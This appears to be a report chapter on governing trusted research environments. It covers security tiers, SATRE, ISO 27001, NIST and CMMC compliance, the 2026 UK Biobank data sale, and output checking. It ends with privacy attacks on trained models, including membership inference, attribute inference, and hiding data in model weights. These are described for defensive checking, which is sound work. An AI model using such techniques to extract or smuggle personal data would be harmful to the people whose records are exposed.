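The Alan Turing Institute runs nothing at Tier 4, and its staff turn away projects at that level. According to its *Sensitivity tiers*, the institute had never worked on a Tier 4 project and had done only limited thinking about what one would need. Its *Security objectives* warns other organisations to be especially careful if they want to use the software at Tier 4, because the institute's suggested controls are unfinished. For Tier 4 projects, its *Project classification* advises the team to consider seriously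 whether to do the research at all.

Refusing was reasonable for an institute that mostly handled health and commercial data, but its work may be changing. *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, from UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, sets out a future for the Turing in national resilience, security and defence. Arenas and colleagues defined Tier 4 for this kind of work, so the institute would probably have to build a Tier 4 environment or use someone else's.

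Some AI projects also need more processing power than a TRE has. *FRIDGE* (O'Reilly, 2026), a talk by the Turing's director of research engineering, describes a system that extends an existing TRE's rules to part of a supercomputer. A team would keep its approvals and its tier when it moved to the larger machine. This matters most at Tier 3, where a shortage of processors might otherwise tempt a team to argue for a lower tier.

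### SATRE, and how the Turing scored itself

Data Safe Haven is one way to build a TRE. SATRE, the Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments, is a specification for evaluating any TRE. A group led by the University of Dundee, with the Turing as a partner, wrote it after consulting around 60 organisations. *A UK Specification for Trusted Research Environments* (Sood, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version, which had 160 statements sorted into 28 capabilities, such as risk management and output management. The group announced SATRE 2.0 in July 2026. DARE UK's *SATRE 2.0 is here* describes its main addition, a set of requirements for TREs that work together without pooling their data.

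Each SATRE statement is mandatory, recommended or optional. Operators score themselves 0 if they don't meet a statement, 1 if they meet it with much room for improvement, and 2 if they meet it well. They can claim a capability once they score at least 1 on all its mandatory statements. Under *Computing technology and Information Security*, an operator must block connections to the internet by default and keep projects apart. SATRE only recommends penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, and checks that nobody has misconfigured the network.

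In SATRE's *Alan Turing Institute Data Safe Haven*, the Turing scored its own working TRE. It claimed every capability it scored, but gave itself zeros for monitoring the network for misconfiguration, scanning for known weaknesses and rehearsing its response to an incident. Staff had no automatic way to check the running system's configuration, and they didn't regularly check it manually because that would have taken too long.

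These zeros weaken the best argument for infrastructure as code. Arenas and colleagues had said that a written definition would let people audit an environment meaningfully. The Turing could audit the definition, but it couldn't readily confirm that the running system still matched it. Its penetration testers likewise attacked each major release of the software in a separate test environment, not the production systems. The evaluation describes older deployment scripts that the institute was already replacing, so some of these gaps may have closed.

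The Turing was candid in publishing its scores, and a data provider can learn far more from them than from a statement that it follows the Five Safes. But operators can still score themselves generously. On one governance statement, the Turing gave itself a 2, the top score, while admitting that it did not formally audit the organisation that runs its TRE. It reasoned that no outside body required it to share the results.

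SATRE offers no formal accreditation, so operators can publish their scores unchecked. Even so, a recent review found that nearly half of the UK organisations that provide sensitive data through TREs had aligned with it, according to the University of Dundee's *SATRE 2.0 sets new standard for secure data research collaboration* (2026). Data providers who want an independent assessment usually ask for another standard, most often ISO 27001.

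### ISO 27001

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation that follows it identifies its risks, decides how to treat each one, assigns people to do it and reviews the results. An annex to the 2022 edition lists 93 controls, from background checks to backups. The organisation may leave out a control if it can justify doing so, and it records its choices in a statement of applicability.

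A commercial certification body carries out the audit, and a national accreditation body supervises the certifier. Auditors read the institute's documents, then visit to interview staff and check samples of evidence. For example, they might check whether the accounts of five people who left last year were closed on time. A certificate lasts three years, and auditors make a shorter visit at least once a year.

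Certifiers charge by the day and need more days when the certificate covers more people. A university with 20,000 staff would therefore pay a lot to certify everything, and would first have to make every department comply. Most universities that want a certificate get one for a single service. University College London did this for its own TRE, which shares the name Data Safe Haven with the Turing's software but is separate from it. The staff time spent writing procedures and collecting evidence costs more than the certifier's fees.

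An organisation that does not fully meet the standard gets a list of "nonconformities" to correct. If it leaves a major one uncorrected, the certifier can refuse, suspend or withdraw the certificate. There is no fine, though the organisation may lose data contracts that depend on the certificate. Audit reports are normally private, so outsiders rarely hear about a failure.

ISO 27001 is common among British TREs, according to the *UK Sensitive Data Research Infrastructure Landscape Review 2025* (2026). *Aligning TRE Assurance Frameworks in the UK* (Johnston, Sheane and colleagues, 2026) also lists several schemes that overlap with it, including the NHS security toolkit, the government's Cyber Essentials scheme, accreditation under the Digital Economy Act and a draft scheme for NHS environments. A TRE may have to provide evidence of the same control for several schemes, worded differently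 each time, and data providers struggle to tell whether two certificates are equivalent. Johnston and colleagues have mapped the schemes onto SATRE in one table, so that an operator can collect evidence once and reuse it.

### NIST SP 800-171 and the NIH

American universities more often deal with NIST SP 800-171, a list of security requirements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute wrote it for organisations outside government that hold "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but is restricted by law. The second revision has 110 requirements, including a second proof of identity at login, logs that can link an action to a person, and encryption of data sent over a network. The standard gives organisations much less room to choose their own controls than ISO 27001 does.

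The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has extended the standard to controlled-access human genomic data, such as the DNA sequences of study participants, which researchers must apply to use. Under agreements made or renewed since 25 January 2025, the researcher's institution must attest that the systems holding the data meet SP 800-171. Institutions abroad can rely on the equivalent ISO standards.

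The university checks its own compliance and an official signs for it, with no outside audit required before the data arrives. The cost depends heavily on where the researchers already work. A university with a compliant environment can move the project there. Otherwise it has to build one or rent space in a commercial cloud, and geneticists used to a fast shared cluster may have to use a smaller machine with a queue. The NIH gave institutions six months' notice, which is not long for a university that has to buy equipment.

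The NIH can cut off access to the data if an institution breaks the agreement. The best-documented penalties come from defence research, where universities had to meet the same standard years earlier. In October 2024, the US Justice Department announced that Pennsylvania State University would pay $1.25 million to settle allegations about 15 contracts with the defence department and NASA. The government alleged that the university had not put required controls in place between 2018 and 2023, had misstated when it would do so, and had used a cloud provider that didn't meet the defence department's requirements. A former chief information officer of the university's Applied Research Laboratory started the case and received $250,000 of the settlement. The university did not admit liability.

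The Justice Department brought the case under the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for government money, so it did not have to show that anyone had stolen anything. A university missing 20 controls may lose a contract if it admits this, but if it knowingly claims to have them, it can owe up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

### CMMC

The defence department concluded that it couldn't rely on contractors' own reports, and created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Level 1 covers basic contract information, with 15 requirements and a yearly self-assessment. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and uses the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Some Level 2 contractors may assess themselves, but others must hire an accredited assessor every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements meant to defend against the most capable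 attackers, and government staff carry out the assessment.

At Level 2 an organisation starts with 110 points and loses 1, 3 or 5 for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on how serious the gap is. An organisation with at least 88 points can pass conditionally if only certain lesser gaps remain, and then has 180 days to close them. The department began putting CMMC into contracts in November 2025. In the next phase, scheduled for 10 November 2026, outside assessment becomes the usual condition for Level 2 work.

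In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that an outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a larger organisation about $118,000 over three years, and a self-assessment about $49,000. It left out the cost of the controls, reasoning that contractors should already have put them in place. A university laboratory without them could easily spend more on new systems and the staff to run them than on the assessment.

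A case against the Georgia Institute of Technology shows what the department was worried about. In a 2024 lawsuit, the Justice Department alleged that one of the university's cybersecurity laboratories had done defence research without a security plan until at least February 2020, and without antivirus software until December 2021. In December 2020 the university had reported a score of 98 out of 110 for its whole campus. According to the government, the score was for an imaginary system, because no campus-wide one existed. Two members of the university's security team had raised concerns. Georgia Tech argued that the work was fundamental research, meant for publication, and that the rules did not cover it. Its research corporation settled for $875,000 in September 2025 without admitting liability.

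An outside assessor would have asked to see the system behind the score of 98, so CMMC should be good at catching scores reported for systems that don't exist. It can do less about a laboratory that keeps its defence data on a machine the assessor doesn't know about.

### From a certificate to a secure environment

When an institute cites a certificate as proof that material is safe with it, the full argument runs like this:

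1. The standard contains the controls needed to stop the attacks this material is likely to face.
2. The certificate covers every system and person that handles the material.
3. The assessor could tell whether the controls worked.
4. The controls still work today.
5. Therefore the material is secure.

SP 800-171's controls are weakest for AI. The standard protects the confidentiality of information and was written with documents and databases in mind, so an institute could meet all 110 requirements and then publish a model that reveals records from its training data. It also wasn't designed for the most capable attackers, which is why CMMC has a Level 3. ISO 27001's weakness is that an organisation can knowingly accept a risk, record the decision and keep its certificate.

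Certification often covers too little because institutes have good reasons to keep its scope small. A TRE's certificate doesn't cover the laboratory next door, where a researcher may have a copy of last year's dataset. A data provider can at least check what is covered by reading the scope printed on the certificate. If the environment is awkward to use, an audit may find no problems because researchers do their real work elsewhere.

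Assessors mostly see documents, samples and whatever staff show them. They can confirm that a firewall policy exists and look at some of the rules, but they seldom try to break in. The Turing's self-assessment shows that an institute can meet every mandatory statement in SATRE without having a practical way to check the configuration of its own running system.

An audit's findings become less reliable over time. If an auditor visits in March and an administrator mistakenly opens a port in April, the port could stay open for eleven months before the next yearly audit. Automatic nightly checks would catch the mistake much sooner and would probably cost less than another audit.

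Certification is weak evidence that a particular dataset is safe, and somewhat better evidence that an institute has staff responsible for protecting it. It also makes neglect harder to hide, because someone has to sign a claim that a whistleblower can later contradict. A hospital deciding whether to send its scans should ask for the certificate's scope, the list of controls the institute left out, and the date someone last compared the running system with its approved configuration. If the institute can't supply that date, it has a gap that the certificate won't reveal.

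## Checking what leaves the environment: the UK Biobank breach

An auditor can confirm that an institute has an export procedure, but the procedure protects patients only if someone applies it to every file. Statistical disclosure control means changing or withholding research results so that nobody can learn a confidential fact about an individual from them. In a TRE, staff or software do this during the output check, at a point often called the airlock.

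A checker has to determine whether a file contains results or the underlying records and, if it contains results, whether someone could work backwards from them to a person. Statisticians have studied the second question for decades. UK Biobank had no check in place for the first, which sounds much easier, when sellers in China advertised its participants' data in April 2026.

### Small counts and subtraction

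The most familiar danger is a table cell that describes one or two people. Many TREs set a minimum count, often five or ten, and researchers have to merge, round or remove anything below it. UK Biobank (2026) says in its report on the breach that its guidance is to round counts in published results to a multiple of five or more.

Hiding a small count doesn't protect it if readers can calculate it from the total. Suppose a clinic reports 48 patients with mild disease, 37 with moderate disease, a hidden number with severe disease, and 88 patients in all. The hidden number must be 88 − 48 − 37 = 3. UK Biobank therefore tells researchers to calculate totals from the rounded counts, or to leave the hidden counts out of the total.

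Subtraction also works between two separate results, which is called differencing. Suppose a team reports that 12 people earn an average of 30,000 a year. It later drops one of them and reports that the remaining 11 earn an average of 29,000.

12 × 30,000 = 360,000

11 × 29,000 = 319,000

360,000 − 319,000 = 41,000

The person who left earns 41,000. Both averages cover more than ten people, so each would pass a minimum count of ten. If the team had rounded both averages to the nearest thousand, a reader could only have narrowed the salary to between 29,500 and 52,500.

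A checker who looks at one file at a time won't notice this. A project that has exported 200 tables has 19,900 pairs to compare, and the table that completes the subtraction may be in another team's paper. Websites that let visitors browse statistics are even riskier, because a visitor can request many overlapping groups. UK Biobank asks for at least 100 participants in each cell on these websites.

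### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

A fixed rule such as "no cell below ten" is quick to apply and easy to automate, and two checkers will reach the same answer. But it can allow tables that reveal private information and block tables that pose little risk. Suppose a table shows that 12 people in a village took an HIV test and all 12 were positive. The rule allows this table, yet anyone who knows that a neighbour took the test now knows the result. The same rule would block a table showing that 3 of 9,000 volunteers from all over Britain had a seizure after taking a new drug. Few readers could work out who the three were, and the seizures may be the study's most important finding.

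A checker who uses judgement would probably stop the village table and release the drug table. The checker must understand both the statistics and what an outsider might already know. Two such people may disagree, and a researcher with a deadline may wear one of them down. A sensible compromise is to apply the rule by default and let researchers argue for an exception. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* describes software that supports this approach by testing results as the researcher produces them and leaving the final decision to a person.

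### How UK Biobank gave access

UK Biobank is a charity that recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and has followed their health since. In 2012 it began letting researchers download de-identified data. Their institutions signed a contract, the Material Transfer Agreement, promising to keep the data secure, not to share it, and to delete it when the project ended, usually after three years.

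UK Biobank defends this model by saying that the software and computing behind today's secure environments didn't exist in 2012. That is fair for very large-scale genetic analysis. But by then the Office for National Statistics had been giving academics controlled access to confidential records for years, so the idea was available.

The downloads became riskier as the study grew. At first, researchers received the data they needed for a specific question. In 2016 and 2017, when genetic data became available, UK Biobank began releasing broader datasets for open-ended exploration. By mid-2024 it had provided downloads to more than 4,000 projects.

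In 2020 UK Biobank began building a cloud system, the Research Analysis Platform, with £20 million from the Wellcome foundation. It did so mainly because the complete genetic sequences of 500,000 people were too large to send out. Researchers could use the sequences only on the platform but could still download most other data. In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default for all data, with exemptions for some groups, including imaging researchers whose tools the platform lacked.

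The new block applied to the files that UK Biobank supplied and marked as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download files they had made themselves, since journals require them to publish results. Nobody checked whether a "result" was the supplied table with a few changes. UK Biobank's rules forbade downloading such a table and its compulsory training covered researchers' obligations, so the protection depended on researchers following the rules.

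UK Biobank nevertheless described its access model in terms of the Five Safes. Under "safe outputs" it listed its review of researchers' publications, which takes place after files have left. Most secure environments for health data already had an airlock. In March, before the breach, the privacy campaign group medConfidential noted in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the charity claimed to run a TRE, apparently without output checking. HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* later made the same criticism more gently, saying that UK Biobank's safe outputs had "lagged behind best practice".

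The charity knew about the gap too. Consultants began helping it to specify an automated checking system in March 2025. That year it also agreed with NHS England and the government to keep family doctors' records off the platform until output checks were in place, although hospital diagnoses for the same volunteers remained available there without those checks.

UK Biobank had also had a warning about careless researchers. Journals increasingly ask scientists to publish their code, and some scientists had uploaded participants' data along with their code to GitHub, a public code-sharing website. Geekweek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne*, a Polish summary of an investigation by The Guardian, describes one file with hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. With a volunteer's consent, the journalists found the volunteer's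 record using only a month and year of birth and the details of one major operation. UK Biobank sent GitHub about 80 legal requests to remove data between July and December 2025. It also introduced daily automated scans for misplaced data and suspended access for a major American university, according to its statement to participants.

### Three listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank or similar studies. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

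Ian Murray told MPs on 23 April that at least one of the three datasets seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers (*Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, 2026). The data had no names or addresses. It could include sex, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, lifestyle habits and measurements from biological samples, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026).

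UK Biobank's analysts could trace the data because its records carry coded participant numbers that the charity can match to a particular project. They posed as a buyer for the listing that the anonymous researcher had reported, and obtained screenshots. The codes led to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead then said that a postgraduate who was not registered on it had used a registered colleague's login, exported the data and offered it for sale.

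A contractor obtained a sample from another listing, and the analysts traced it to Tongji Hospital. The explanation there was that a temporary employee, also unregistered, had got into the platform through a registered researcher's account.

The remaining listing is still partly unexplained. Its screenshot contained codes from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The project lead in Beijing obtained the dataset from the seller and said it did not come from the project. UK Biobank's analysts agreed and matched it to a project led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. The analysts could not explain how codes from the Beijing project ended up in the advertisement.

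UK Biobank banned the Second Xiangya and Tongji hospitals and the two named in the Beijing project. Alibaba removed the listings. UK Biobank was investigating a separate tip-off about MUMDATA, a Chinese company that sells training in medical data analysis. The charity had traced a screenshot in the company's teaching materials to a project at Soochow University, but couldn't link the sample dataset it had received to a particular project.

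Much of this account comes from the institutions where the breaches took place. The Oversight Committee, a group of board members and outside advisers that investigated for UK Biobank, said the charity had little opportunity to verify what the institutions reported. The committee didn't know why the sellers acted or who stood to gain. UK Biobank was still reviewing the platform's access logs, which go back to mid-2024 and may be incomplete.

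The belief that nobody bought the data may also be wrong. Sellers advertise on Xianyu but deliver files by other means, such as a cloud drive. Alibaba can see whether someone paid through the site, but a buyer and seller who met there could have completed the sale elsewhere.

UK Biobank considers it unlikely that anyone will identify a participant, and knows of no case in 14 years where someone did so without the participant's help. But a person who found a neighbour's record would have no reason to report it. Of the about 425,000 participants the charity could contact, 276 had asked to withdraw by 22 May and 158 had confirmed.

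### The nine recommendations

The board accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations on 1 June, and UK Biobank published them three days later. Two address delays in informing the board and participants. The full board heard about the breach a week after the first email, and many participants learned of it from the media. The committee wants serious incidents to be reported to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours, and the charity to be able to write to every participant on the same day.

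The committee also asked for an outside review of the charity's computer security, although hacking played no part in this case. It asked for a dedicated security team to look for misuse and for data exposed online. A separate review will cover how researchers get access and whether the penalties for breaking the rules are strong enough. The board is to reconsider how much risk it will accept. Because the evidence on identifying people from de-identified data is weak, the committee proposed that UK Biobank and similar studies jointly commission research on this.

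The other two concern the data directly. UK Biobank has to build an airlock to stop downloads of individual records from the platform, and it has to remove the copies that researchers already hold, which may be harder. About 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download data before the change in 2024. Some 700 had not confirmed deletion after their contracts ended, and about 200 had exemptions that let them keep downloading. The contract allows UK Biobank to audit deletions, but an auditor can't prove that no copies remain.

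### Closure and reopening

UK Biobank shut the platform on the morning of 23 April, which stopped analyses that were still running. It told researchers to expect access again in early May. At that point it planned to limit the size of exported files and monitor them daily, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*.

File size is a poor guide to content. A genome-wide association study, which tests points across the genome for links to a disease, might report 10 million results at 50 bytes each, or 500 megabytes. A table with 100 bytes about each of 500,000 participants would be only 50 megabytes. A limit low enough to block the table would also block the legitimate results. By June the committee had decided that the platform should stay closed until UK Biobank had a proper output check.

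On 2 July the government published its own response, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). The guidance tells government-funded organisations that hold human genetic data how they are expected to decide who gets access and which security requirements apply. It also covers applications from abroad. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), major holders are expected to enable research through secure data environments, with protective measures based on the Five Safes. Ending routine downloads therefore became a matter of government policy as well as UK Biobank's own policy.

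In *UKB-RAP* (2026), Rory Collins, the charity's chief executive, then announced a phased reopening from September. At first, researchers would be able to run analyses but not take out results. A manual check of results, with limited capacity, would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. He extended every project by six months. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* set three conditions: outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the public bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each institution had to be up to date with its training, reports and deletions. UK Biobank was also adding controls on uploads from untrusted sources.

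The platform did not reopen in September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that Collins said on 22 October that an independent security company had approved the platform and that UK Biobank was waiting for the government and the health data bodies. By SC Media's figure, more than 20,000 researchers had been shut out for six months. When the platform reopened, it would require two-factor login and log users out automatically after 15 minutes of inactivity. Some researchers would remain barred because they had not removed participants' data from their code repositories.

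By late November the reopening seemed close or already under way. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), posted on 26 November, invited users to a session on 16 December about the "staged reopening" and what they could take off the platform. UK Biobank had said it hoped to accept new applications in late 2026. UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) postponed the next data release to the first half of 2027.

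The date for the automated check has also moved. In April, UK Biobank expected it around the end of 2026. The most detailed schedule, in an annex to the committee's report, has the airlock ready in October or November 2026 and the software that assesses the files ready between April and June 2027, so Collins's "early 2027" looks optimistic.

### Manual and automated checks

Our Future Health, another large British health study, uses a manual airlock. A researcher submits a request, and a reviewer checks that the findings match the aims of the study and then examines the files in detail. Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe* describes the reviewers as a support team who help researchers get useful results out, which a program that only returns "rejected" can't do.

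Manual checks are hard to staff at UK Biobank's scale, where it estimated they would take more than 80 full-time staff. If each worked 1,500 hours a year, 80 checkers would have about six hours a year for each of 20,000 researchers. That might be enough for someone who exports a few tables before submitting a paper, but not for someone who exports intermediate results every week. With fewer staff, the queue would grow quickly, which would tempt researchers to breach the rules by working around the checks.

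Paying 80 people to check files manually also looks less extravagant after the closure. If each of 20,000 researchers lost just two weeks of work, the total was about 770 working years, more than a team of 80 would work in nine years. UK Biobank could also have started with a smaller team and a strict limit on exports, roughly as it now plans to do.

UK Biobank expects automated checks to be more reliable and consistent than manual ones, but its report gives no measured error rate for either. A hypothetical example shows why these rates matter. Suppose researchers submit 100,000 files a year and 100 of them contain participants' records. If software caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, staff would review 95 bad files and 1,998 harmless ones, or about 2,100 files instead of 100,000. The software would classify about 98% of files correctly, but five bad files would still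 get out, and any one of them could contain records of all 500,000 volunteers.

The two methods also fail in different ways. A tired reviewer may approve a table without reading it properly, and nobody can read a file with 10 million rows. Software can scan the whole file, search for participants' codes and compare its columns with the original data. It can also check each export against all earlier ones, which makes it much better placed to catch differencing. But it will mostly find the kinds of leak its designers thought of, while a reviewer might also question something unexpected, such as an asthma study exporting a table about dementia.

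Neither reliably stops someone who deliberately disguises data as results. For example, an "average" for a group of one is that person's record. A researcher could also remove the codes, rearrange the columns or spread the data over months of small exports that each look ordinary. Limiting exports to a few standard formats makes this harder, but it also blocks some unusual, legitimate work.

For a platform of UK Biobank's size, the best arrangement is probably for software to check every file and release only the simple, low-risk ones. People would review the rest, along with a random sample of the files the software released. Without that sample, UK Biobank would have no way to learn how often the software was wrong.

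### Would an output check have stopped the breach?

The committee concluded that once UK Biobank has an output check, manual or automatic, the incident "should no longer be possible". This is nearly right if the sellers took the data the way UK Biobank believes they did, by altering tables of individual records and downloading them as results. A reviewer who opened a file with a row of diagnosis codes for each of 500,000 people would have seen at once that it wasn't a result.

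UK Biobank believes the advertised data was exported from its platform, but some of it could have come from an earlier download. The project at the Second Xiangya Hospital had been running for several years and had legitimately downloaded data before the rules changed. The project's lead confirmed that the postgraduate exported data from the platform, but UK Biobank had not finished checking the logs when the committee reported. An output check on the platform would not have stopped the release of data that had already been downloaded. Nor would it protect the downloaded data that about 1,200 projects still held in April 2026. The last of those projects are due to end by April 2027.

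An output check also doesn't stop people from borrowing logins. An unregistered person who uses a colleague's account can still photograph the records on screen, and two-factor login won't keep them out if the colleague reads out the code. Westminster Brief's *UK Biobank Data* reports that one speaker in the House of Lords rejected the idea that the breach was down to "a few bad apples", because the platform itself had let the data out. The criticism is fair, and the airlock addresses it. The account sharing at hospitals is a separate problem, which UK Biobank can influence only through training, monitoring and bans.

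UK Biobank was already scanning the internet for exposed data, and its platform provider was monitoring for unusual downloads, but the scans did not flag the listings. The committee's independent risk expert wrote that without the anonymous email, UK Biobank might not have known that its data was for sale.

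## When the output is a trained model

The airlock that UK Biobank is building should catch a table of participants' records. A researcher who has trained a model will also want to take out its weights. A checker can merge a table row that describes one patient with another row, but a model has no separate row for each patient. Each patient's record changes many weights slightly during training, so the weights mix whatever the model retains about one person with what it retains about everyone else.

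### What a model file contains

A saved model often holds more than weights. *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) lists the model's layout, the names of its variables, the state of the training program and, for some types of model, training records. A support vector machine, for example, classifies a new patient by comparing them with selected patients from the training data, so the file has to include those patients' records. A researcher who didn't know this could export those records by accident. A checker can prevent that by refusing types of model that store records, without needing to understand the weights.

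Deliberate smuggling is harder to catch. A model file is large and unreadable, so someone could hide far more data in it than in a table of averages. A model with 50 million weights, which is small by current standards, takes up about 200 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Someone could overwrite the least significant byte of every weight with smuggled data, changing each weight by less than 0.01%. The model would still work, and the 50 megabytes of hidden data could include a short record of every UK Biobank participant.

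### How a model leaks its training data

A trained model can reveal something about the people in its training data even if the file stores no records and nobody has hidden data in it. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to tell from the model whether a given person's record was in that data. The attacker already has the record, or much of it, and learns only whether the person was included. If a hospital trained the model on patients from its HIV clinic, being included reveals the person's diagnosis.

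In attribute inference, also called model inversion, the attacker knows part of a record and uses the model to work out the rest. Jefferson and colleagues trace the idea to Matt Fredrikson, who showed that a model for predicting drug doses could reveal sensitive facts about the patients whose data it was trained on.

A model memorises training data when it retains particular records as well as the general patterns in them. In the clearest cases, an attacker gives a generative model the start of a record and the model produces the rest exactly.

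Overfitting makes these attacks easier. A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training data that don't hold for other people. It then tends to be more confident about training records than about new ones, and an attacker can exploit the difference. Suppose a model is at least 99% confident in its predictions for 900 of the 1,000 patients in its training data, but for only 300 of 1,000 similar patients outside it. An attacker who guesses that a patient was in the training data whenever the confidence reaches 99% will identify 90% of the patients who were (the true positive rate) and wrongly flag 30% of those who weren't (the false positive rate). If the model had learned only general patterns, it would be about equally confident for both groups and the attack would do no better than chance.

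Avoiding overfitting doesn't fully prevent a model from revealing its training data. Jefferson and colleagues cite an attack that extracted training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, even though the model was not overfitted.

An average result can also hide serious leaks. If an attack identified 100 patients with certainty and guessed at random for another 99,900, it would be right 50.05% of the time, barely better than guessing for everyone. In *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026) therefore argue that developers of models that generate health records should test for leaks patient by patient. TREs already apply a similar standard to tables, where one revealing cell is enough to stop a release.

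### Checkers without tools

For years, TREs let researchers train models but had no sound way to decide whether the models could leave the environment. In a study published in 2022, Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed staff at 14 TREs in Britain and 6 elsewhere. According to Jefferson and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, none of these TREs had mature procedures or tools for checking models. The TREs relied partly on manual checks that were probably inadequate. Staff couldn't read the model files and didn't understand the risks they had to assess.

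Jefferson and colleagues suggested that checkers inspect the training code and test the model themselves. A TRE could withhold 10% of a large dataset from the researchers, so that its staff had records that were certainly not used in training. If the model did much better on the researchers' data than on the withheld records, it had overfitted. The GRAIMATTER research project followed with recommendations for TREs in September 2022, and its members also helped develop software for checking models.

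### SACRO-ML, from training to report

SACRO-ML is a free software package that Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*. It steers researchers away from risky settings before training and runs attacks on the finished model before release.

Suppose the team with the linked clinic and housing records predicts asthma attacks with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 60, to divide patients into small groups called leaves. Its prediction for a new patient depends on which leaf they fall into.

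The TRE's staff write their limits into a settings file that researchers can't change. One limit is the smallest number of patients allowed in a leaf. The default in the standard software is one, so a leaf can contain a single patient, like a table cell with a count of one. The asthma team then trains its forest with SACRO-ML's version of the usual tool, which works the same way but warns them if a setting breaks the TRE's limits. For some other types of model, SACRO-ML automatically switches to a training method with differential privacy.

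When the team asks to release the model, the software checks whether anyone changed the settings after training, which would make a risky model look safe. It can then run three simulated attacks.

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, tests whether a particular patient was in a model's training data. It trains many stand-ins for the model, called shadow models, on samples of similar data, some with the patient and some without, and records each one's error for that patient. If the real model's error is typical of the shadow models trained with the patient and unusual for those trained without, the attack classifies the patient as a member of the training data.

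A second membership attack gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage. The software takes the model's predictions for its actual training and test patients and trains another model to tell the two groups apart. No outsider would know which patients were in each group, so the result is meant as a worst case that also allows for attacks nobody has invented yet. It isn't a mathematical limit, because someone who has the weights can examine more than the predictions.

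The attribute attack removes one value from a patient's record, such as their type of heating, and tries every possible replacement. If one value makes the model clearly more confident than the rest, the attack guesses that value. Otherwise it answers "don't know". The software compares how often the attack succeeds for training patients and for test patients:

attribute risk ratio = share of training records guessed correctly ÷ share of test records guessed correctly

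If the attack correctly predicts the home heating of 12% of training patients and 10% of test patients, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model reveals no more about its training patients than about anyone else. The comparison is essential because any useful model allows some inferences about people outside its training data. For example, a model that links damp homes to asthma helps someone guess whether a stranger with asthma lives in a damp home.

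The checker receives a readable report on the settings and the attacks. The checker and the researchers still have to discuss how much risk is acceptable, because the software doesn't determine that, but they now have measurements to use. For example, a ratio of 1.2 may matter for HIV status but not for heating.

### Screening out risky models

LiRA takes a lot of computation because it usually needs 50 to 100 shadow models. In *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, Preen and Smith (2025) looked for ways to identify vulnerable models with less computation. They tested decision trees, random forests and a related method called XGBoost on six datasets, most of them medical, covering about 73,600 combinations of data, model and settings.

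Settings that were risky on one dataset were usually risky on the others. Preen and Smith therefore derived simple rules from a single dataset of intensive-care patients and used them to predict which settings would fall in the riskiest fifth on other datasets. Across the three types of model, the rules were right 91% to 95% of the time on average, though always answering "low risk" would be right 80% of the time. The rules also identified between 78% and 98% of the riskiest settings on each new dataset. Deep trees with very small leaves were typical of the risky settings.

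In one test with random forests, avoiding the riskiest settings lowered the attack's score by 0.13 and the best model's score by only 0.005, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So a TRE can reasonably ban these settings without first proving that a particular model leaks.

Preen and Smith's second filter tests the finished model with checks that TREs already use for tables and regressions, such as whether any group is too small and whether the model has too many parameters for the amount of data. Models that failed these checks were nearly always vulnerable to LiRA, but many that passed were vulnerable too. A checker can therefore use the filter to refuse a model but not to approve one. A sensible checker would apply the rules before training, run these checks afterwards, and save the full attacks, which take more compute, for the models that remain.

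The attacks were often weak. On a strict measure that allows very few false positives, LiRA did significantly better than chance for only 451 of the combinations. Its results were almost always significant on another measure, which compares the records it was most and least confident about. Two checkers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model by choosing different measures, and specialists have not agreed on which to use.

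### Differential privacy

Simulated attacks reveal only the weaknesses they are designed to find. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the result of training, and this guarantee holds against every attack, including future ones.

Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of models it might produce,

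Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger privacy guarantee. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases outside the limit set by ε, and practitioners usually set it far below one divided by the number of people in the data.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to answer "member" for a certain patient. If the patient's record was in the data, the probability of that answer is the true positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate. Therefore

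true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

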